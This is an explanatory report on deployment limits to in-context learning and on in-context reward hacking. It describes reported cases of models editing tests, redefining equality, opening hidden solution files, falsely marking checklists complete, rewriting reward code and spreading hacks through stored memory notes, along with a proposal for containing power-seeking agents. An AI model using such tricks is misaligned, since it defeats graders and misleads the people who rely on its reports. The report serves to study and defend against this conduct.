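# Deployment constraints on in-context learning: context resets, memory limits and frozen weights

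## What a model can still learn after training, and how deployers limit it

During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, but its behaviour can still change because its output also depends on the text it is given, which may include a record of what it tried earlier and how that went. This is useful in most cases. For example, an agent (a model that works through tools such as a code editor or a browser, over many steps) can try a second fix after seeing the first one fail. But an agent can also learn from the same record how to get a good score without doing the work. Deployers, the companies and teams that put models to use, can limit this learning by clearing the text, restricting or inspecting stored notes, withholding scores, capping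 the amount of text a model reads, and keeping the weights fixed.

### Weights and context

A model can draw only on its weights and its context, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson Anthropic wrote for users of its Claude models. The weights hold what the model learned in training. The context is all the text it reads when it produces its next output, including the user's question, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, search results, tool output and any notes from earlier sessions.

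The context window is the largest context a model can read at once, measured in tokens, which are pieces of words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists windows of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent can fill even that, because its context also includes its own actions and every tool result.

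Suppose someone tells a model that in their family a "norrel" is a sock that has lost its partner, and then asks for a note to a flatmate about the laundry. The model will use the word correctly, but it will not have the definition in a new conversation, because its weights have not changed. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that the context causes while the weights stay fixed. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Like the sock example, one of its tests required the model to use a new word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. The paper describes training as an outer loop, in which a model picks up broad skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs while the model reads one stretch of text. It leaves open whether the model learns anything new in the inner loop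 or only recognises a pattern from training. "Inner learner" is a convenient name for whatever procedure in the frozen model produces the change in behaviour.

### Past attempts and rewards in the context

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the attempts and rewards but leaves the weights unchanged. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version in *Reward Is Enough*. After each attempt, they prompted the model with the same task and all its earlier answers, each with its score labelled "Reward". The answers improved as this record grew, on an arithmetic puzzle, on creative writing and in a simulated science environment.

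Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, give a compact notation for the loop. Let $q$ be the task description and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, meaning the probabilities with which a model with weights $\theta$ chooses its next action. Let $\tau_i$ be the trajectory of attempt $i$ (the record of what the model saw and did), $r_i$ its reward, and $\phi$ a function that writes the pair out as text. Before attempt $t$ the context is

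$$C_t = (e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}), \quad \text{where each entry } e_i = \phi(\tau_i, r_i),$$

and the model acts according to $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$.

The subscript $t$ belongs to $C$ and not to $\theta$, so the behaviour changes from attempt to attempt although the weights do not. At the first attempt the list is empty and the model behaves as training left it. At the tenth it is reading nine earlier attempts with their scores. A deployer who has tested the model only at $t = 1$ has not tested the policy that runs at $t = 10$. (How much of the improvement comes from the rewards, and how much from having past attempts to imitate, is in dispute; Kwon and colleagues credit mostly the attempts.)

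Working agents rarely keep such a tidy list. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of learning in changing environments, use a looser definition that fits them better:

$$C_t = \text{pack}_B(\text{past attempts with rewards, demonstrations, memories and summaries, other feedback})$$

Here $B$ is a budget, and "pack" stands for the software that selects, formats or compresses the material to fit it. A deployer can therefore intervene at several points.

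### Hacks found in use and hacks stored in the weights

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers of the score did not intend. The clearest cases come from programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. One task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but its test treats 7 as not prime. A program that follows the instructions fails, so a model can pass only by cheating, for example by adding a special case for 7. Some models edited the tests despite being explicitly told not to, and others redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

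An inner learner could discover a reward hack during use even if training never taught it. Suppose a model makes two honest attempts at an impossible task and scores zero on both. With those failures in its context, it edits the test file on the third attempt and scores one. From then on, $C_t$ contains a worked example of the hack with a high reward.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this sequence in models that are now old. In one task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when it could see its reward, reflect on how to do better and try again in the same context. Because the task rewarded only cheating and the researchers prompted the reflection, the 2% doesn't indicate how often the model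 would cheat in ordinary work. The result does show that a few rounds of feedback can lead a model to a hack that it didn't find in thousands of separate attempts.

Newer models show a similar pattern with less prompting. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the whole history in context, and hid a file containing the solution in a mock file system. Three of the five models opened the file, often only after several games, and once they had used this hack they almost always used it again. The other two never hacked in this set-up.

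Other hacks are already in the weights when a conversation starts. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its hack rate on one set of ImpossibleBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Such a model can hack from an empty context without learning anything more, so resetting the context doesn't remove the hack. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes training-stage from inference-stage reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code generation, uses "in-context reward hacking" for the kind that needs no change to the weights.

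*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on impossible software tasks. The rate was 29% without any memory and 74% when the model could read notes it had written during earlier, legitimate repairs of outdated tests. A perfect rule about memory could at most remove that 45-point difference. The remaining 29% can't be attributed to the weights alone, because each run could last up to 300 messages and the model could also have learned during the run.

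### The five limits

| Limit | What it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Context reset | The whole of $C_t$, which goes back to an empty list | Stored notes, files in the workspace, hacks already in $\theta$ |
| Memory limits and audits | Notes and transcripts that enter $C_t$ from earlier sessions | Learning within the current session |
| Restricted feedback channels | The rewards $r_i$, and test results or reactions inside $\tau_i$ | Imitation of past attempts, and the model's own guesses about its score |
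| Cap on context length | The budget $B$, and so the number of attempts that fit | Any hack short enough to describe in a few lines |
| Frozen weights | $\theta$ | Everything that happens through $C_t$ |

Frozen weights differ from the other constraints in that most deployers did not choose them as a safeguard. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says most agents run on a frozen model because updating weights continually is costly and complicated. It adds that when the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) lists three places where adaptation can reside: the context, an external artifact that the system retains, and the parameters. Freezing the weights rules out the parameters and leaves the other two, where the material is usually text that people can read and delete. A deployer who starts to update weights after release gives up some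 of that advantage.

Persistent memory is the main way a model's learning survives a reset. The model writes a note in one conversation, and the software inserts it into a later one before the user's first message. A deployer can forbid such notes, restrict what goes into them, or audit them. What an audit can cover depends first on what the auditor can see. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial agents, distinguishes memory that users can view from internal memory that may stay hidden, and notes that agents store some items without being asked.

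Memory can be audited before a note is stored or after the agent has acted. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an audit before storage, which checks whether the earlier interaction supports the full meaning of a proposed note. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers, audits afterward and reports whether the agent violated each loaded memory, whether the memory shaped what the agent did, or whether it had no visible effect. Both need some record of history. Without one, an auditor can inspect what the memory contains now but cannot trace which item led to a past action, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes. Even with good records, reading the notes may not be enough, because Liang and colleagues found that the apparent breadth of a note did not consistently predict how unsafely the agent would act on it.

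Feedback is harder to shut off than the single symbol $r_i$ suggests. A feedback channel is any route by which a model finds out how well its outputs worked, including error messages, a user's thanks and another agent's reply. A deployer can remove the score from the record and still leave a line in the trajectory showing that all tests passed.

A cap on context length is the bluntest of the five, because it pushes out useful experience along with the harmful kind. It does affect learning, since Song and colleagues saw performance drop when they shortened the context. Some deployers will want a cap anyway for reasons unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

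### Full resets, handover notes and compaction

After a full reset, the next run receives only the task $q$ and the standing instructions, which is rarely enough for a long project. In an engineering post on coding agents that run for hours, Anthropic describes a reset with a handover, in which the software clears the window, starts a fresh agent, and gives it a structured document with the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction instead continues the same run with a shortened history. As the window nears its limit, the software holds back the user's next message and prompts the model to summarise the conversation so far. It then replaces the history with the summary and sends the message.

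A handover note and a compaction summary both change $C_t$ in the same way, by replacing a long list with a short text. For reward hacking, the wording of that text probably matters more than which procedure produced it. A handover that records "feature 4 finished, feature 5 next" passes on no technique, while a summary that includes "login test passes once the expected value is edited" passes on the entire hack. Both procedures are meant to keep the work going, so a good summary would retain a detail that helped the last run score well, and neither procedure is designed to filter such details out.

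The word "reset" can also be misleading. In reinforcement learning, each new episode resets the environment, for example by clearing the game board or restoring files to their original state, but the agent may keep its context. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), every episode begins with a fresh environment, but the agent keeps the full transcript of all earlier episodes to encourage learning across them. A deployer who restores the test environment between tasks but keeps the transcript has created the same setup.

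### What the evidence has to settle

An evaluation of any limit should measure how much harmful learning it prevents, excluding hacks already in the weights. A low cheating rate after a reset is little evidence that the reset worked if the rate was just as low before it.

Limits on harmful learning can also prevent useful learning. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. Allowing multiple submissions with feedback instead of a single submission raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. The gains from learning can be much larger. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory of verdicts and corrections had 2.6 times the single-trial success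 of a baseline that looked things up in a fixed collection.

Deployers may not keep a limit in place as agents run longer, as happened with Anthropic's coding agents. The engineer who built them needed context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because that model tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. The resets used extra tokens, took time and added complexity. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineer dropped the resets and let the agents run as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The resets were not introduced to prevent reward hacking, but dropping them also removed any protection they gave against it.

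## What theory says about resets and fixed weights

Anthropic's engineer dropped context resets because a newer model could finish its work without them. What a deployer gives up by dropping resets depends on how a model with fixed weights learns and how far back it can draw on experience. Researchers have studied both since 2016 as meta-reinforcement learning, in which ordinary training produces a network that can learn by trial and error. Most of their tasks are tiny by today's standards, but the effects of a reset are easiest to see in them.

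### Learning that continues after training stops

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. They drew a task at random, such as a new maze, and let the network make several attempts at it. They called each attempt an episode and the whole series a trial. At every step the network received what it could observe, its own last action, the reward for that action and a flag showing whether the episode had ended. The researchers kept the hidden state from one episode to the next and cleared it between trials, when they drew another task. In an agent built on a language model, the context corresponds to the hidden state, a session to a trial, and a context reset to the clearing between trials.

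Training adjusted the weights $\theta$ to raise the total reward over a trial:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k\right]$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$ and $n$ is the number of attempts in the trial. The full objective also discounts later rewards. Because the sum covers all $n$ attempts, a poor first attempt can increase the total if it reveals something useful for later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as an implicit need to explore a new task as fast as possible. If the trial contains only one attempt, gathering information for a second attempt does not increase the objective.

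In the maze experiment, the network's successful first attempts at 1,000 new small mazes took 52.4 steps on average, and its second attempts took 39.1. The weights were identical in both, so the hidden state accounts for the difference. If the researchers had cleared the hidden state after the first attempt, the second would have started from the same state as the first and taken about 52 steps again. The network had trained with two attempts per maze, but the researchers also let it make up to five. The third, fourth and fifth took about 43 steps, so the network kept most of its gain but didn't improve further.

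On small random decision problems with ten attempts each, the network earned more than every hand-designed algorithm in the comparison. With a hundred attempts, several of those algorithms earned more than it did. Duan and colleagues think the network did well in the short trials because it stopped exploring sooner and used what it had already found.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested the same idea on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. They trained a network on 20,000 problems with two arms and 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and gave it 300 new problems. The network still learned which arm was better. It lost less reward along the way than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this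 problem. Wang and colleagues stress that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights, including in how fast it learns and how it explores. A developer who knows the training algorithm well may therefore know little about the learned procedure.

When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, its performance on a bandit problem fell to chance. Withholding feedback is most effective in this setting because only the reward distinguishes a good arm from a bad one. A coding agent has other feedback to learn from.

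### How many past attempts the learner needs

A network can also acquire an inner learner by imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved the complete histories, from the first clumsy attempts to the skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from the history before it. The training loss was

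$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(m)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(m)}, o_t^{(m)}\right),$$

where $m$ counts the tasks, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that happened earlier. The player in these histories keeps getting better, so the transformer can predict the next action accurately only if it also predicts the improvement.

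With its weights fixed, the transformer then improved at new tasks by reading the record of its own attempts. A comparison network trained only on expert play failed to do this in most settings. Language models train on many accounts of people failing and trying again, so these models may pick up a similar ability without reinforcement learning, although this experiment didn't test that.

In the training bandits, the odd-numbered arms were the better ones 95% of the time. One test reversed this pattern, favouring the even-numbered arms. The transformer learned the new pattern nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated did, so its choices at the start of a session were a poor guide to its choices at the end.

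Laskin and colleagues also trained versions with different context lengths on small grid tasks where the agent must find an invisible goal. The agent needed two to four attempts in its context to learn near-optimally. The first signs of learning appeared when the context was about as long as one attempt, probably because most of the previous attempt is then still in context when a new one starts. This suggests that a context limit shorter than one attempt could prevent learning across attempts.

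These numbers don't transfer directly to language models. Each version trained at its own context length, so the comparison shows how much context a network needs to develop an inner learner, not what happens when someone shortens the context of a model that already has one. Each attempt was also a raw record of 20 or 50 steps. A language model can describe an attempt in one line, and many such lines fit within a cap of a few thousand tokens.

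In another experiment, the researchers filled the context in advance with part of another agent's history, ranging from near-random to near-expert play. The transformer improved on that history until it played almost perfectly, and it improved faster when the history was better. The network trained on expert play mostly stayed at the level of the history it was given. When an agent with persistent memory loads an earlier transcript, it may therefore start the new session with much of the improvement already made, before any attempts of its own in that session.

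### A worked example with 100 attempts

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. On each attempt it has a 2% chance of finding a way to score without doing the task, and once it finds one, it uses it for the rest of the session. (Roth and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in their Wordle games.) How much difference does it make if the deployer resets the context every five attempts?

Let $p$ be the chance of discovery on each attempt and $n$ the number of attempts in a session. The agent begins attempt $k+1$ without knowing the trick only if all $k$ earlier attempts missed it, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Adding this up over the session gives the expected number of attempts that begin without the trick:

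$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1-p)^k = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

This count includes the attempt on which the agent makes the discovery. All the remaining attempts use the trick, and their expected number is

$$U(n) = n - \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}.$$

For one session of 100 attempts, $0.98^{100}$ is about 0.133, so the fraction is 43.4 and $U$ is about 57. For a session of five, $0.98^5$ is about 0.904, the fraction is 4.80 and $U$ is 0.196. Twenty such sessions give about 4 uses in total.

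| Attempts per session | Sessions | Expected discoveries | Expected uses after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 36.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 56.6 |

Resets slightly increase the number of discoveries, because the agent can find the same trick again in a later session, but they reduce how much the agent uses the trick after finding it. When sessions are short, $U(n)$ is close to $pn(n-1)/2$, so doubling the session length roughly doubles the total use of the trick over 100 attempts.

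Now suppose the agent writes one line about the trick in a file that every later session loads. The chance that the agent still doesn't know the trick after $k$ attempts is again $(1-p)^k$, but $k$ is now the number of attempts across all twenty sessions. The expected number of uses therefore returns to 57.

An imperfect audit gives a figure in between. Suppose an auditor checks each such note once, before the software stores it, and catches nine out of ten. A session that starts without the trick has a 9.6% chance of finding it, and so a 0.96% chance of passing on a note. On average, about 18.3 of the 20 sessions start without the trick and use it 0.196 times each, while the other 1.7 use it on all five attempts. The total is about 12 uses, more than two thirds of them due to the few notes the auditor missed, because a stored note affects every later session.

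The same calculation applies to honest techniques. If the agent instead has a 2% chance of finding a quicker way to locate bugs, the same resets cut the number of attempts that use it from 57 to 4. A notes file can carry the technique across resets, but it could also carry the hack.

The constant 2% chance of discovery is a simplification. An agent with several failures in its context may start looking for shortcuts. The chance of discovery would then rise during a session, and short sessions would help more than the table indicates.

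### Agents that gain nothing after the episode ends

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Its design restricts what the agent can gain, whereas resets restrict what an agent can remember. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps.

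BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then all the rewards for that episode are fixed. Gaining money or power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward it is maximising. This removes the usual reason to expect a capable reward-maximiser to try to seize control of its reward.

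Sealing the room is not enough for the proof, because the agent has to learn how the world works and could get it wrong. For example, it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which would give it a reason to trick the operator into starting something that later changes that number. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than the true model, which can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, which makes the algorithm need far too much computation to run. Given these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only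 with harmless models approaches one as the penalty on memory increases. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the period before that happens.

BoMAI also updates its beliefs using the full history of earlier episodes, but its objective covers only the current episode. By contrast, a deployer who clears a model's context removes the memory but leaves the objective as training made it.

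The sealed episode doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. If BoMAI learned in one episode that the operator accepts a certain kind of plausible error, it could use that in the next. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because operators can discover the fault, learn from it and try again.

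Deployed agents break most of these assumptions. An agent with a browser, an email account or a shared code repository acts on the outside world during its session, and the effects can feed back to it before anyone scores the work. Some agents have also carried notes between runs that their developers meant to keep separate. It is unclear whether current models maximise anything over a single session. A model that picked up longer-term aims in training would keep them after a reset.

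### Incentives that a short horizon only hides

Training an agent to respond only to immediate reward is also hard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can raise their future scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away exists whenever doing so would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues call it hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

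They tested this with a game in which a learner chooses at each step to cooperate or defect, and the reward also depends on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only its current reward should therefore always defect, even though always cooperating would earn more in the long run.

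Simple learners did defect. Population-based training was then added as an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often came to cooperate, even though each learner still optimized only its current reward, because learners that happened to cooperate scored better and the outer loop copied them. A different algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without an outer loop. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it wrongly credited cooperating now with the benefit of having cooperated before.

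Stored notes can create a similar game. A session can spend effort on a file that helps only later sessions, and that file might contain a good debugging method or a hack. If the deployer resets the context, the session that writes the file doesn't benefit from it. But if a developer compares prompts, memory systems or model versions over several weeks and keeps the ones with the best results, this selection is an outer loop that spans the resets. It can favour versions that leave hacks for later sessions, even if no session plans to.

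Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits another. In the simple tests, swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and very frequent selection. Swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made predictions more accurate and caused larger changes in who used the service and what they wanted to read. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that stronger learners are more likely to find such an incentive.

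Context swapping assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence one another, but agents in one company may share a codebase and the same users. It also depends on passing a learner's gains to a competitor, which removes the learner's advantage when the outer loop compares them. Sessions of one deployed model all run on the same weights, so moving them between workspaces would pass the gains to an identical copy, and the model version as a whole would still score better. A developer would have to rotate competing versions through the same workspaces to get the effect that Krueger and colleagues describe.

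### What frozen weights guarantee

In the notation of the previous section, a model with weights $\theta$ facing task $q$ acts according to $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$. After a full reset $C_t$ is empty, and the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \varnothing).$$

If $\theta$ hasn't changed, this is exactly the policy the model had before its first session, even after a thousand sessions of successful hacking. A deployer's tests of first attempts therefore remain valid for as long as the model is in service. Mistakes are also easy to undo, because deleting a harmful note restores behaviour the deployer has already tested. A developer who had trained the same experience into the weights would need to restore an older copy of the model and lose whatever else it had learned since.

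The guarantee applies to the probabilities of actions, so two runs from the same starting point can still differ by chance. It also requires the rest of the set-up to stay the same, including the standing instructions, the tools and the sampling settings. Even a leftover file in the workspace breaks the guarantee if the agent reads it.

Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee how it will behave once its context fills up with past attempts or stored notes. The weights define a separate policy for every possible context, and a deployer can test only a tiny share of those contexts. Freezing the weights also preserves any disposition that training put there.

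One such disposition is to seek reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that varied training may make this disposition more likely. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is rare at first. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of that reasoning multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

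A simple count shows why this could happen. Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one environment, a habit that works only there could be reinforced all 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them is reinforced at most 10 times. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that, could still be reinforced in all 100.

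Arguments about why traits spread during training have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This gives researchers a shared way to test such arguments.

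It is still uncertain how far the hypothesis about variety applies to real models. Apollo and OpenAI have measured reward-seeking in trained models, but vigji (2026) did not find the effect when repeating the test on the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

If the hypothesis is right, developers face a trade-off, because variety also produces a useful inner learner. Duan and colleagues note that their network had to adapt because different tasks called for different strategies. If one strategy had worked for every task, the network could have ignored the rewards in its input.

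In the example with 100 attempts, a model that looks for ways to please the grader would start with a higher chance $p$ of discovering the trick. If $p$ is 30% instead of 2%, resetting every five attempts lowers the expected uses after discovery only from 97 to 45. At 100%, the agent uses the trick on every attempt, however often the deployer clears the context.

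## Experiments that put rewards and past attempts in the context

In the example with 100 attempts, frequent resets reduced how often an agent could reuse a shortcut, but not its chance of finding one. Withholding feedback could reduce that chance. An agent that never sees its score may not notice that an odd shortcut raised it, so it has less reason to try the shortcut again. The protection this gives depends on whether a language model learns from the scores in its context or mainly from the attempts recorded next to them. Several research groups have tested this by altering or deleting the scores, and their results conflict.

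### Learning from a bare number

Song and colleagues used a loop in which the model received only its earlier answers, a numerical score for each, and a short instruction, with no criticism or advice. In one version, they alternated between asking for an answer unlike any earlier one and asking for the best answer the model could build from the high-scoring ones.

The main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 puzzles within 50 attempts. It solved 49% when the researchers instead drew independent answers and counted a puzzle as solved if any of them was right, and 47% with Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its own answers in words. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the method finished about 20% ahead of the others with GPT-4.1 mini. The advantage was less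 clear for a model that already reasons at length. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode improved from 67% to 80% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but reached 83% with Self-Refine.

GPT-4.1 itself produced the scores in the Game of 24. In response to a separate prompt, it rated from 0 to 3 how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. Withholding the official score therefore doesn't stop this kind of learning, as long as the model can grade its own work. For reward hacking, however, self-grading is limited because it can't reveal a flaw in the deployer's grader that the model doesn't already suspect.

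Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, when they kept only the last three attempts in the context, and when they removed the scores and just asked for a different answer each time. The last result suggests that the gains didn't come from variety alone.

The clearest sign that the model learned from the score itself came from a task it couldn't solve from memory. It had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and each draft was scored by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. The drafts kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent sampling soon levelled off. If a model can infer the wording of a hidden text from a series of scores, it can presumably also infer what a hidden grader fails to check.

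Two studies offer some evidence of how models process rewards internally. In Qwen3-32B, Song and colleagues examined 2,048 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. In 29% of them, attention to an earlier answer varied with its reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 3 70B has internal signals resembling reward-prediction errors, the differences between expected and received reward that many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from. These measurements show that models register rewards, but not how much a reward changes the next answer compared with the rest of the context.

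### Learning from right and wrong answers

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on a new question every time, so it couldn't succeed by improving an earlier answer. In one task, the model read a bank customer's query and chose one of 77 categories. The software then stated in words whether the choice was right, but never gave the correct category after a mistake. This is bandit feedback, in which the learner finds out the result of its own choice and nothing about the alternatives.

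Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank queries rose from 6.2% to 72.2%, but only when the software selected which past attempts to put in the context. The models did not learn effectively when the context held every past attempt, right and wrong. They learned well once the software dropped the wrong answers, though accuracy still sometimes fell suddenly before recovering. Monea and colleagues made learning steadier by including each past success with a probability of 10%, so the context held a different random selection for each question.

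When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, the models barely improved on their starting accuracy, although inverting only 10% of the verdicts did little harm. This is good evidence for restricting feedback, at least on tasks where a model can't tell by itself which of its guesses were right.

The filtering matters for a different reason. A filter that keeps only successes conveys the score even if the model never sees one. Suppose that on some hard tasks 5% of an agent's attempts use a hack that always passes, and the other 95% are honest and pass one time in ten. Hacks then make up one twentieth of the full record. Among the stored successes their share is

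$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.34.$$

If a deployer hides the scores but stores only successful runs, a third of the examples the agent sees would be hacks.

### Hacks that appear after feedback

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), an early work on harm, defines in-context reward hacking more broadly than this report does. Under its definition, in-context reward hacking happens when a model optimises an objective during use and causes harmful side effects along the way, even if it raises its score exactly as its designers asked.

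Pan and colleagues identified two processes that lead to this. In output refinement, the model keeps revising what it produces. In their example, an agent told to increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In policy refinement, the model changes how it acts. An agent that gets an error when it tries to pay a bill might move money from an account that nobody told it to touch. Tests on a fixed set of questions miss both processes, because the harm develops only as the model's outputs change what it reads next. This kind of feedback is also hard to withhold, because engagement on a social network is public and an agent needs error messages to do its job.

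McKee-Reid and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that repeated feedback can lead a model to cheat. They took five tasks from earlier research on models trained to cheat and gave them to models without that training. In the checklist task, claiming the work was complete earned a reward of 1, and an honest report earned −1. After a low reward, the model could reflect and try again.

GPT-4o-mini's 2% was the lowest rate among the four models. The highest was 97%, and the more capable models generally needed fewer rounds to start cheating. Extra attempts alone can't explain the high rates. On single attempts, o1-mini cheated 1.1% of the time, and at that rate only about 10% of runs with ten independent attempts would include a hack. Reflection never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the code that computed their reward, which was the most serious hack available.

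The prompt was unusual because it stated that the models were in reinforcement learning training, that a preference model scored them, and that neither the user nor the training process could see their reasoning. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The models received the score along with their past attempts, their own written reflections and a request to improve, and the researchers didn't remove these one at a time. Even without the score, any model asked for a reflection could have inferred that it had failed, because the software requested one only after a low reward.

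McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the high-reward answers it had found through reflection. In two of three runs, the fine-tuned model sometimes rewrote its reward function on the first attempt, with no earlier attempts in its context. This never happened when the training answers came from single attempts. The cases were very rare and the experiment was small, but it shows how a hack found in context can enter the weights if a developer trains on successful transcripts.

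Written feedback can do harm even when it includes no score. In *COBALT*, a model wrote a program, software ran it and returned one failing test, and the model revised the program. Some tests were deliberately given wrong expected answers. Both open and proprietary models sometimes abandoned a correct program to satisfy a false test, for example by hard-coding the wrong answer. In one case the first version passed every valid test, but the revision failed most of the 16 hidden ones. This may be partly because models trust the tests too much, since they can't always tell whether the test is wrong or they misread the problem. Hiding the test results would prevent this, but the model would also lose the valid results that help it fix real bugs. Training on examples that included false test results made the models more robust.

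### What newer models do

More recent models often need less encouragement. In the Wordle games of Roth and colleagues, the three models that opened the solution file did so without being asked to reflect. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), models moved around small text maps that give a visible reward and also keep a hidden score for what the designer wanted. One map is a boat race in which the agent should go around a circuit. GPT-5-mini instead settled into stepping on and off one rewarded tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Its hidden score was 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4.

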